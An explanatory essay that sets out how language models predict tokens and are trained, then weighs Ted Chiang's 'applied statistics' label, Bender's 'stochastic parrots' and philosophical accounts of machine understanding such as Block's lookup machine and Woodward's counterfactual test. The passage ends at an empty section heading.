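# Do language models understand, or only predict? What the label "applied statistics" gets right and leaves out

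## How does a language model write by predicting the next word?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to write everything from recipes to code. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece, then one piece is picked and added to the end, and the process repeats. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested generating text from word probabilities in 1948. The newer parts are the type of neural network that computes the probabilities, which was designed in 2017, and the enormous amount of text used to train it.

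A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or piece of a word. The programs that split text into tokens don't always cut words where a linguist would. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common splitting program cuts into "un", "h" and "appiness" and then converts into the code numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Since the program can always use smaller pieces, down to single letters, a model can take in any word, however unusual.

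A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. In notation:

P(next token | earlier tokens)

The upright bar means "given". Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their draft textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. The network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Suppose the program picks "all". The network then runs again on "So long and thanks for all", and this time "the" is the most probable next word, at 0.77.

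A language model answers questions the same way. If the text ends with the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", "Charles" is a likely next token. Once "Charles" is added to the text, "Darwin" is likely to come next.

### Predicting from counts

Where do the probabilities come from? The simplest method is to count. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook's chapter on word-counting models, use a text of three sentences:

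- I am Sam
- Sam I am
- I do not like green eggs and ham

The word "I" occurs three times, followed twice by "am" and once by "do", so P(am | I) is 2/3 and P(do | I) is 1/3. The word "am" occurs twice, once before "Sam" and once at the end of a sentence, so each of those outcomes has probability 1/2. Repeating this for every word gives a table of probabilities, which is enough to generate sentences. Two of the three sentences begin with "I", so the chance of producing "I am Sam" is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/9. The last factor is the chance that the sentence ends after "Sam".

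The table can produce sentences that are not in the text, such as "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham", because every pair of neighbouring words in that sentence appears in the text. Its probability is 1/18, the same as that of "Sam I am", which is in the text.

"I like ham" is a good English sentence, but "like" never follows "I" in the three sentences. The table therefore gives that step a probability of zero, which makes the probability of the whole sentence zero, the same as for "I eggs not".

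More text is of limited help. Shakespeare's works run to 884,647 words, counting punctuation marks, with a vocabulary of 29,066. That allows about 844 million different word pairs, so nearly all of them have a count of zero. A single preceding word is also a poor guide to the next one, but counting longer sequences makes the problem much worse, because there are about 7 × 10^17 possible four-word sequences. "It cannot be" has only seven continuations in Shakespeare, and text generated from four-word counts starts to reproduce lines from the plays. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the entire web is too small for counting whole sentences, because people keep writing new ones.

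The crudest way to fix the zero counts is to add one to every count. This makes "I like" possible, but gives it the same small probability as "I eggs", since both had a count of zero. Better fixes exist, but this kind of table still stores every word as a separate item, with no record that "like" is the same sort of word as "love" or "want".

### What a neural network does instead

A neural network replaces the table with a calculation. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. The network ends by giving each token in the vocabulary a score, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *The Philosophy of Language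 Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that such a system learns a task from data by adjusting its weights, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote for it.

This avoids the "I like ham" problem because words that occur in similar surroundings tend to get similar vectors. A network trained on many sentences containing "I love" and "I want" will usually give "I like" a sensible probability, even if that pair never appeared in the training text.

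The transformer, introduced in 2017, relies on a mechanism called attention. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy." A reader takes "it" to mean the class. In the network, the vector for "it" starts out generic. At each layer, attention computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. If "class" gets a heavy weight at the position of "it", the vector for "it" comes to carry information about the class. A model that writes from left to right has no access to "easy" when it processes "it", so some of the processing that determines what "it" refers to must happen at "easy". Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, and individual ones can specialize, for instance in matching verbs to their subjects.

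### The training loss

A new network has arbitrary weights, and its predictions are useless. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. The procedure is to show the network a stretch of real text, compute its probabilities for the next token, and look up which token actually came next. A single number, the loss, measures how badly the prediction did:

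loss = −ln P(the token that came next)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the network gave the right token a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.22. If it gave that token only 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce very large losses. An algorithm then works out in which direction a tiny change to each weight would lower the average loss, makes those changes, and moves on to more text. During pretraining, the network always predicts the next token from what the human author wrote, not from its own earlier predictions. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

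Suppose a model predicts the next word in the three sentences about Sam from the previous word alone, and that word is "I". If it gives "am" a probability of 2/3 and "do" 1/3, its average loss over the three cases is about 0.64. If it gives "am" 0.9 and "do" 0.1, the average rises to about 0.84. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the counts. So the counting table and the neural network have the same target, and on a text this small, with one word of context, the table already reaches it. They differ on long contexts that have never occurred before, where the table has no entry but the network still computes an answer from its weights.

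The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published a recent model family along with its data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger of the two models, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors.

### Picking a token

At each step, the network outputs a list of probabilities for the next token, and a separate, much simpler piece of code chooses one. The code could always take the most probable token, but Jurafsky and Martin note that the resulting text is generic and often repetitive, and that the same prompt would produce exactly the same text each time. The usual alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, like rolling a weighted die. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many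 of them that pure sampling picks one fairly often, and the sentence stops making sense.

A common compromise is a setting called temperature. The program divides all the scores by this number before converting them into probabilities. In the textbook's example the four candidates after "So long and thanks for" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and the temperature changes the odds like this:

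| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

At a low temperature, the model almost always picks the most probable word. As the temperature rises, the choice depends less on the network's probabilities and gets closer to uniformly random. Because the words are drawn at random, a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question even though its weights haven't changed.

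### From predictor to assistant

A model that has only been pretrained continues text well but follows instructions badly. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their chapter on later training, reprint two failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it produced "The small dog crossed the road." Both are reasonable continuations, the first because one exercise often follows another in a text, but neither is what the user wanted.

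Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant by training it further on examples, human preferences or checked results. Developers usually start by collecting instructions paired with good responses, then train the model on this much smaller dataset with the same next-token loss as before.

The next stage of training uses preferences. People, or increasingly other language models, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In one pair from the textbook, about whether garlic helps with colds, the preferred answer is "It can be helpful against colds, but may make you stink." The rejected one suggests that garlic might be among the best natural antibiotics. One common method trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgments, then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. A newer method skips the reward model and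 trains the language model directly on the pairs.

For some tasks, such as maths problems and code with tests, a program can check the result, so no human opinion is needed. Developers call training on these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used in training, it has two parts: the model generates answers, and a trainer updates the weights based on them. The update makes answers that pass the check more probable and answers that fail less probable. The Olmo developers removed prompts that the model already solved too often, because it had little left to learn from them. Pretraining scores each token against text a person wrote, whereas this stage scores the finished answer, so a solution can get full marks even if nobody has written it before.

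Olmo 3's reasoning version was trained on example answers, then preference pairs, then checked results. This post-training took about nine days for the larger model, compared with 47 days for everything before it. The stages overlap somewhat, though, because Ettinger and colleagues had already mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of the earlier training.

That reasoning version also shows how current systems have moved away from answering immediately. It writes a long intermediate text, working through the problem step by step, before it gives its final answer. The loop is the same, but each intermediate token becomes part of the text so far, so a calculation written out in the first paragraph can affect the tokens in the tenth. Some models let the user choose how much of this reasoning they do. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family, compares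 several levels of "reasoning effort".

Many current systems also call tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes these systems as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that runs the model repeatedly. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as for a web search, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This loop can repeat many times without a person stepping in. Developers have also begun to train models directly for this kind of tool use. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes one such attempt, in which a program checks whether the model called the right office-software functions, in the right order and with the right details.

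Every step in this process is arithmetic, a random draw or ordinary code, and few people who argue about language models would deny it. They disagree about whether such a process can amount to understanding what the text is about. The answer depends partly on what understanding requires and partly on whether training a system to predict limits it to predicting. They also disagree about the name. Some critics would rather call all of this applied statistics than artificial intelligence, and it is not obvious what people gain or lose by that description.

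## Who calls AI applied statistics, and what are they claiming?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested "applied statistics" in 2023, when Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times asked what he would call artificial intelligence instead. The technology blogger John Gruber (2023) reprinted part of the interview. Chiang repeated a Twitter exchange in which one person asked what artificial intelligence was and another replied, "A poor choice of words in 1954." He also objected to words such as "learn", "understand" and "know", and to chatbots using the pronoun "I". He thought this vocabulary encouraged everyone, including people who know how the systems work, to see sentience where there is none.

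He didn't mean this as an insult. In the same interview he called it "genuinely amazing" that a statistical analysis of a large body of text could yield so much, but he didn't think it made the tools intelligent. He suspected nobody used the more precise name because it wasn't "sexy". He also thought that language becomes meaningless without the intention, emotion and purpose that people bring to it.

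Someone who calls AI applied statistics could be claiming any of these things:

1. Language models come out of statistics, and they work by estimating probabilities from data.
2. People easily read a mind into fluent text, so they should be careful with words like "know" and "think".
3. Language models don't understand what they write.

Chiang believes all of these claims. Few people dispute the one about method. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make the training text as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation, and they used it long before neural networks existed. People disagree about the warning and, much more, about the denial of understanding.

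### Chiang's 2025 interviews

Chiang explained his view at greater length to Crockett (2025), in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*. He again used the words "genuinely amazing", this time for the ability of a statistical model of the internet's text to rephrase something in any style, which he said no one would have predicted. But he complained that language models are unreliable. He compared a language model to a person who has read the answer to your question without really understanding it and is trying to put it in other words. In his view, attaching a calculator or a search engine doesn't solve this, because an unreliable program still controls the reliable tools.

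Chiang then made a stronger claim, that language models are "not engaged in reasoning any more than a telephone switchboard was". People used to compare the brain to a switchboard, once the most complicated machine anyone had built, but they weren't tempted to conclude that switchboards think. Language models only seem to reason, he said, because they can simulate conversation.

The comparison explains why people would be fooled if language models didn't reason, but it isn't evidence that they don't. Language models can answer maths questions correctly, which a switchboard can't, and that ability needs explaining. As evidence, Chiang mentioned papers suggesting that more data and processing power bring diminishing returns. That is relevant to making pretraining bigger, but much less so to training a model on checked answers, a different method that has become a standard part of building reasoning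 models.

Another of his arguments applies however well a system performs. A better printer can produce a bumper sticker that reads "Baby don't hurt me" faster and in bold red capitals, but it is no closer to feeling pain. Chiang said something similar about preferences. A woodworker may look after a chisel for years, but the chisel doesn't want to be sharp, and Chiang thinks AI systems have no preferences either. If he is right, the reason has little to do with statistics, because a chatbot made entirely of hand-written rules wouldn't want anything either.

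In June 2025 he even recommended statistical methods to scientists. Speaking to Erickson (2025) in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, he endorsed a physicist's comparison of machine learning to the electron microscope. Machine learning might let researchers find patterns in data they would never spot unaided, much as the microscope lets them see things too small for the eye. But he dislikes generative AI, where a person types a short prompt and gets a long text or a detailed picture. He calls this a "dilution of intention" because the person makes hardly any of the choices in the result.

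### Where "artificial intelligence" came from

The name "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, a year later than in the Twitter joke. John McCarthy coined it in a funding proposal for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College, which he wrote with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. Shannon had already helped found the statistical approach to language seven years earlier, when he suggested generating text from word probabilities. They planned to work on programming languages, neural networks and machines that improve themselves, among other things. They started from the conjecture that someone could, in principle, describe learning and every other part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it.

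The linguist Emily Bender argues in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the phrase was "a marketing term" from the beginning. She says McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name for a mixed set of problems that would appeal to the funder and set their work apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. By calling their main assumption a conjecture, she argues, they avoided having to support it and could proceed as if learning and intelligence were computable.

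This is a plausible account of what the name was for in 1955. But every grant proposal has to appeal to a funder, and a name that helps raise money can still be accurate. The proposal also used the word "conjecture", which ordinarily means a claim that somebody hopes is true but hasn't shown, so it at least made its assumption explicit.

Bender has a better argument about how people now use the term "AI". They apply it to programs that predict the shape of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend films and match photographs of faces. She says these are separate systems, each built for its purpose, and that giving them one name suggests a single technology does all these jobs, which creates "the illusion of something that can learn flexibly". She is clearly right about protein predictors and film recommenders. Her argument fits language models less well, since the same chat model can translate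 a letter, summarize a report and write code.

Bender discusses one defence of the name "AI", a 2024 paper by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, who want cognitive scientists to reclaim AI as a tool for studying the human mind. On this approach, a researcher describes a mental ability as a computational problem, then asks whether any computer could solve it even in principle. If none could, that counts against the researcher's theory of that ability. Van Rooij and colleagues reject what they call "makeism", the belief that people can rebuild human cognition in a machine and will come to understand it that way. Their paper therefore defends a research programme and does not support calling a chatbot intelligent. Bender doubts that even the research programme can reclaim the name, given how companies use it.

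A simpler defence is that "artificial intelligence" names what researchers are trying to build, while "applied statistics" names one way of trying. Bender's own history of the field includes ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot, which used hand-written rules and no statistics. One rule swapped pronouns and added a stock phrase, so that "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" "Applied statistics" would be the wrong name for ELIZA, and it would also cover opinion polls and insurance tables, which nobody thinks of as AI. It describes language models much better, though it covers only how they are made.

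### The stochastic parrot

The other famous phrase, "stochastic parrots", comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* asked whether language models were getting too big. The largest model it lists had 1.57 trillion adjustable numbers. Much of the paper is about energy use, cost, and training data too large for anyone to document.

The paper defines a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training data, "according to probabilistic information about how they combine ...". "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and parrots are known for repeating words they don't understand. The definition combines a claim about method with a denial of understanding. Bender and colleagues separately warn that people tend to "impute meaning where there is none", which can mislead researchers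 as well as the public.

Salvaggio (2026), an artist who writes about AI, read the passage sentence by sentence and found three denials. Bender and colleagues say that a language model's text isn't grounded in an intention to communicate, in "any model of the world", or in any model of what the reader is thinking. Salvaggio mostly accepts the first, since a language model writes only when prompted. On the second, he thinks a model reflects how people talk rather than how things are. Giving it a live train timetable makes it more useful but doesn't change this, because the model receives the timetable as more text.

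He finds the point about the reader hardest to accept. Developers now train models on people's judgments of which answer is better, so the industry is tuning the text to an imagined reader. The 2021 paper came out before ChatGPT, when this kind of training was far less common.

Bender and colleagues also justified their denials by saying that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Salvaggio anticipates the objection that the internet is full of people sharing their thoughts with listeners, and answers that the data contain only the words those people wrote, not the intention behind them. That seems a fair answer about intention, but it works less well for the model of the world, because what people write to each other contains a lot of information about things such as trains. Researchers can look inside a network trained on that writing to find out whether it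 has formed some internal picture of a railway.

### What the parrot's authors say now

Two of the paper's four authors returned to the phrase in 2026. In March, Margaret Mitchell denied in the title of a Medium post that AI is a stochastic parrot. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, she separates language models from "AI systems" and says the systems don't count as parrots. She also defends the phrase as protection against "anthropomorphic traps", in which people treat a program as human.

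The distinction makes sense, given that many products now combine a language model with search, calculators and code that runs the model repeatedly. In *On Flocks*, Salvaggio similarly says he is "stepping back" from the parrot when he describes agents, and he prefers the term "stochastic flocks". With this distinction, an impressive product no longer counts directly against the 2021 claim, because the other parts might explain its performance. The claim about the language model inside is as strong as before, and critics can still test it.

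*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* accepts that humanizing AI is a problem but disputes that the phrase was coined to prevent it, because the 2021 paper makes that argument in the paragraph after the definition. The definition's wording supports this, since it describes what a language model does and doesn't mention the model's readers. More broadly, the essay complains that nobody defined the parrot critique clearly, so it is refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others. We would expect this if people use the same phrase as a description, a warning and a denial.

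Bender spoke to IEEE Spectrum in June. AInauten's short summary, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, reports her as saying that she meant the phrase only for large language models that generate text, not for all of AI, and that it wasn't an insult. Like Mitchell, she has been explicit about the scope of her label, but she still denies that language models understand. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she says that they only manipulate the form of language and imitate how people use it.

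In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender says that we imagine a mind behind a text because people draw on context and knowledge when they write, but that in this case "that mind does not exist". She partly blames the companies for choosing to have chatbots write in the first person and show the dots that normally mean someone is typing. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Inie also object to saying that a chatbot "makes up" facts or makes "mistakes", and they call the technology "probabilistic automation systems".

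Bender (2024) writes that people often ask how they can know that she isn't "just a stochastic parrot" herself. OpenAI's Sam Altman had similarly tweeted that he was one and so was everybody else. She has decided not to talk to people who won't take her humanity as given. Her decision is understandable, but it leaves open whether evidence could show that the parrot description of language models is wrong.

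In a footnote to her encyclopedia article, Bender offers an "alternative hypothesis" to the claim that language models reason. Under this hypothesis, the model represents how word forms are distributed in text and is used to output likely next words, and the people testing it misread the result as reasoning. She adds that test scores can't establish a capability without a theory of how the system gets the right answers.

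The last demand is too strong if it applies to everything a model can do. Doctors knew for decades that aspirin relieved pain before anyone explained how. But "reasoning" is partly a claim about how a system reaches its answers, and Bender has a point there, because more than one method can produce a high score. In any case, evidence can count against a hypothesis, so anyone who defends the parrot as a hypothesis has to look at the experiments.

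### Why the method doesn't settle the matter

People can easily slide from the claim about method to the denial. Gruber, agreeing with Chiang, wrote that what we have "isn't low-level intelligence but rather high-level applied statistics". Gruber assumes here that nothing could be both. Bender's footnote similarly treats modelling word forms as an alternative to reasoning. They are alternatives only if a system can't get good at predicting words by reasoning about what comes next.

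The sentences about Sam show why this needs an argument. The counting table and the neural network are both applied statistics, but only the network can handle "I like ham". So knowing that a system is statistical isn't enough to tell you how it will handle a new sentence, let alone whether it understands one. Nearly everyone would agree that the table doesn't understand English, but the reason is that it stores only which word followed which. Whether a large network stores more than that depends on what it learned in training.

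Critics who deny that language models understand therefore need a further premise, and they don't all use the same one. Bender's is that meaning can't come from form alone, which she and Alexander Koller defended in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. Chiang relies more on intention. Either premise could fail without the other. A robot that connected words to images from its cameras might meet Bender's requirement but still have no intentions.

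The warning doesn't depend on statistics either. ELIZA used none, yet people credited it with understanding so readily that the tendency is now called the Eliza effect. A person can also take the warning seriously without denying that machines can understand. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then believed the names. He suggested calling the routine G0034 instead and seeing whether its programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. McDermott left open the possibility that a program could pass this test, but people would have to agree on what counts as understanding before they could apply it.

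## What would it take for a machine to understand something?

Philosophers often start from the everyday idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. A mechanic understands an engine because she knows how each part affects the others, not just what the parts are called. This idea is hard to apply to machines because "see" is ambiguous. It could mean having the right internal structure, being able to do the right things, or having a certain conscious experience, and a machine might have one of these without the others.

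Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, offer a way to sort out these possibilities. They treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so every claim about it should name both. They then describe two main accounts of what the relation is:

- **Model-based:** understanding depends on what the system has inside, above all its representations. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses, and that can be wrong.
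- **Ability-based:** understanding consists in what the system can do, such as making predictions or solving problems.

Someone who holds either account can also require conscious experience or the right causal history, meaning that the system's model or ability came from the target in an appropriate way. Chen and colleagues don't say which view is right, and they allow that there may be several kinds of understanding.

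### A table and an equation

Their main example compares two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured falls. When someone enters a time, it finds that time in the table and returns the distance next to it. EQUATION calculates the distance instead:

d = 0.5 × g × t²

Here d is the distance, t is the time, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For a fall of two seconds, EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 4, or 19.6 metres, and for three seconds it gives 44.1 metres.

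On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air resistance, whereas LOOK-UP's measurements reflect it. Does LOOK-UP therefore understand falling objects better?

It does if understanding is just doing well on this test. On a model-based account, EQUATION understands better, because its formula represents how distance depends on time, including the fact that doubling the time always quadruples the distance. LOOK-UP has only a list of separate pairs of numbers. Two scientists could agree on every fact about these programs and still disagree about which one understands more, because one equates understanding with the score and the other thinks the score is only indirect evidence of it.

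An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION, though. Suppose the table has entries for two seconds and three seconds but not for 2.5. LOOK-UP returns nothing, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, which is a good estimate for a stone. Chen and colleagues point out that AI researchers usually care about this kind of generalization to new cases, and if that is the ability that matters, the account favours EQUATION.

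A single new case isn't a very demanding test, however, because a programmer could make LOOK-UP draw a straight line between neighbouring entries. With 19.6 metres at two seconds and 44.1 at three, it would give 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, only 4% more than EQUATION's answer. To tell the programs apart, a tester would have to ask about times well beyond the end of the table.

Model-based accounts also have a problem, because a system might contain the right structure without using it. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Most of us would hesitate to say this person understands the law. This is a good reason to combine the two accounts and require an internal model that guides what the system does.

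EQUATION's model is also strictly false, because it ignores the air that real objects fall through. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding has to be accurate. Some say that idealizations such as frictionless planes help us understand because they leave things out, and others reply that only the true parts of an idealization help. On both views, a simplified model can give more understanding than an accurate list, so EQUATION's lower score is weak evidence that it understands less.

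### Block's stored conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme version of the lookup table. Programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible, perhaps basing those replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A very simple machine stores all the conversations. When you type a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. When you answer, it finds the ones that begin with all three lines, and so on.

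This machine could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that all his brilliant moves are theirs.

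Block's subject was intelligence, but the argument works equally well for understanding. If he is right, no amount of sensible conversation is enough, because how the system produces it also matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour and not because of its internal processes. One obvious flaw is that it runs out of replies after an hour. Block answers this sort of objection by saying that people run out too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. That seems a little too quick, because people stop when they die, not when they reach the end of a script. Block accepts that people may have an unlimited capacity in some idealized sense, but he says that we can describe it only by talking about mental mechanisms, which is what he wanted to show.

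The machine would also be impossibly large. Block starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has a hundred sentences, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, so his machine only has to be logically possible. That is fair, but it limits what the example can tell us about real machines. Olmo 3's pretraining text, for instance, had fewer than 10^13 tokens. No training text could contain more than a tiny fraction of the possible conversations, so a language model that responds sensibly to a new one can't simply be looking it up.

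That doesn't mean the model understands. Block also suggests a smaller hybrid that combines some stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. A critic could call a language model a very elaborate hybrid of this kind, but would then have to explain what the tricks are and why they don't amount to understanding, because the lookup table example explains neither.

### Woodward's test

The philosopher James Woodward has suggested a more informative test than passing for a person. In *Explanation, Invariance, Intervention* (1997), he argues that a good explanation shows that a result was to be expected and also lets us answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" Chen and colleagues apply this to understanding, saying that someone who understands a system can anticipate how changing one part would affect the others, and which changes would make no difference.

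We can try this on the falling objects. If the object had fallen for four seconds instead of two, EQUATION would give 78.4 metres, four times as far. If it had fallen on the Moon, where g is about 1.6, the formula would give 3.2 metres after two seconds, but a person would have to change g first, because EQUATION accepts only a time as input. LOOK-UP's table of falls on Earth contains no number for gravity that anyone could change. EQUATION can't account for an object's shape, so it would give the same answer for a feather as for a stone, which is badly wrong.

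Being able to predict something isn't enough to pass. You can predict the height of a plant from the length of its shadow at noon, but if you lengthen the shadow with a lamp, the plant won't grow. Woodward (2000) says that an explanatory relationship has to tell us what would happen to one thing if someone changed the other, even if nobody could make the change in practice. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a plant whose height depends on water and fertilizer:

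Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Y is the height, X₁ is the amount of water, X₂ is the amount of fertilizer, and U is unknown sources of error. a₁ and a₂ give the effect of each extra unit of water and fertilizer. If a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre, three more litres of water should make the plant about 6 centimetres taller. Hitchcock and Woodward count this formula as explanatory if the plant really would respond that way to some range of changes, even though the formula is nothing like a law of nature.

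The useful questions to ask a language model are about changes it is unlikely to have read about. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the researcher Keyon Vafa mentions the problem of balancing a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and a patch of grass on top of each other. He says language models can put these in the right order, although he thinks their apparent grasp of the world often fails under closer inspection. To apply Woodward's test, we could ask whether the order should change if the ball were flat or the pot upside down. A model that gave the same answer whatever we changed would understand very little, even if its original answer was correct.

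Block's machine would pass Woodward's test in conversation, because its programmers would have written sensible replies to the what-if questions too. So Block's argument still applies to the test in principle. In practice, though, there are too many possible changes for anyone to store all the answers, so a system that keeps passing probably has a more compact way of working out the answers.

### The right causal history

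The philosopher Hilary Putnam described an ant that crawls across the sand and leaves a trail that looks like Winston Churchill. He thought most people would deny that the ant had made a picture of Churchill, since it knows nothing about him. The trail would look the same if an artist had drawn it, so the ant must lack some connection to Churchill that an artist would have.

Chen and colleagues apply a similar thought to an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. Suppose another Alex is so similar that talking to her instead would have left the system in exactly the same internal state. The therapist would give equally good advice to both. One might still say that it understands only the Alex it has talked to. This suggests that a system's causal history helps determine whom or what it understands, but has much less to do with how well it understands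 them.

LOOK-UP does fairly well by this standard. If its measurements are real, every number in its table comes from an actual fall, whereas Chen and colleagues don't say where EQUATION came from. They still think it would be too generous to say LOOK-UP understands gravity, because it is connected only to a particular set of falls, has no model of gravity, and can't go beyond its entries. A language model is connected to falling objects mostly through people who saw things fall and wrote about it, and philosophers disagree about whether such an indirect connection is enough.

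### Does understanding need consciousness?

In *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, the philosopher David Bourget argues that consciousness is central to understanding. He describes Tara, a twelve-year-old who reads that the Sun's volume is 1.3 million times the Earth's. She believes it, and she is good at maths, so she can reason about it well. Then she finds a scale drawing of the two and appreciates how big the Sun is. She hasn't learned a new fact, and her ability to draw conclusions doesn't seem to have improved much, if at all, but her conscious experience has clearly changed. Similarly, a woman who has spent her life in a black-and-white room can know that tomatoes are red, but she understands this better once she sees one.

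Bourget concludes that, with some qualifications, to grasp a thought is to have its content in consciousness. People can have an "aha!" feeling when they have understood nothing, but that is no objection to his view, because he doesn't mean that feeling.

Chen and colleagues suggest a better reply, which is that experience might be a cause of understanding and not a part of it. Perhaps a person can form a good internal model of love only by loving someone, but the understanding is the model, and a machine might be able to acquire it in some other way. This reply also fits one of Bourget's own cases. *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (Bourget, 2015) describes a smoker who knew all about the dangers but quit only when a colleague got lung cancer. Bourget says that she finally grasped the danger, but the change we can observe is a change in ability, since information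 she already had began to guide her decisions.

Bourget's view also has the drawback of implying that even a physicist has only a partial grasp of an electron. He is quite sure that electrons, viruses and galaxies can't be part of the content of our experience. He also thinks we hardly grasp the Sun's volume in cubic kilometres, and that we get by with numerals and rules for handling them. But physicists can explain and predict what electrons do, and answer many questions about what would happen if things were different. Most people would call that understanding, whatever the physicist experiences.

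The claim that understanding requires consciousness is more convincing when the thing to be understood is itself an experience, such as seeing red or grieving. Someone who has never felt grief may be missing something about it that no amount of theory would supply. It is harder to see what a program would be missing about falling objects if it predicted and explained their motion as well as a physicist.

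### Which system, which target, and how well?

If understanding grief requires consciousness but understanding gravity doesn't, a system could understand gravity without understanding grief. Understanding language also has several parts, including grammar, the meanings of words, and what a speaker is hinting at.

We also need to specify which system we mean. "Language models" could mean the whole class, a particular trained model, a model with tools and instructions, or a model and a person together. Chen and colleagues distinguish all of these. If one model fails a physics question, that is evidence about that model, but it doesn't show that no language model could understand physics. And if a model succeeds only when a person guides it through each step, the two together may understand the problem even though the model alone doesn't.

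Understanding also comes in degrees. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around. In a classroom, we would say the child understands why the Earth orbits the Sun. In an undergraduate seminar we wouldn't, and a student who did well in the seminar might not impress a panel of astrophysicists. Each person's understanding stays the same while the standard rises from minimal to everyday to scientific understanding, with ideal understanding as the limit.

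Accounts of understanding differ on what makes it deeper in one system than in another. On a model-based view, Newton's laws give a deeper understanding of planetary motion than Kepler's laws, because we can derive Kepler's laws from Newton's. On an ability-based view, a system understands more deeply if it succeeds in a wider range of situations.

So the question "do language models understand?" can be answered both yes and no without contradiction. A more useful question would be, for example, "Can this model, without web access, describe what would happen to a falling object under changes that a physics student could handle?" Researchers can test that. They would still have to decide whether passing is understanding or evidence for it, but they would know what they were disagreeing about.

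### Does "it is statistical" rule out understanding?

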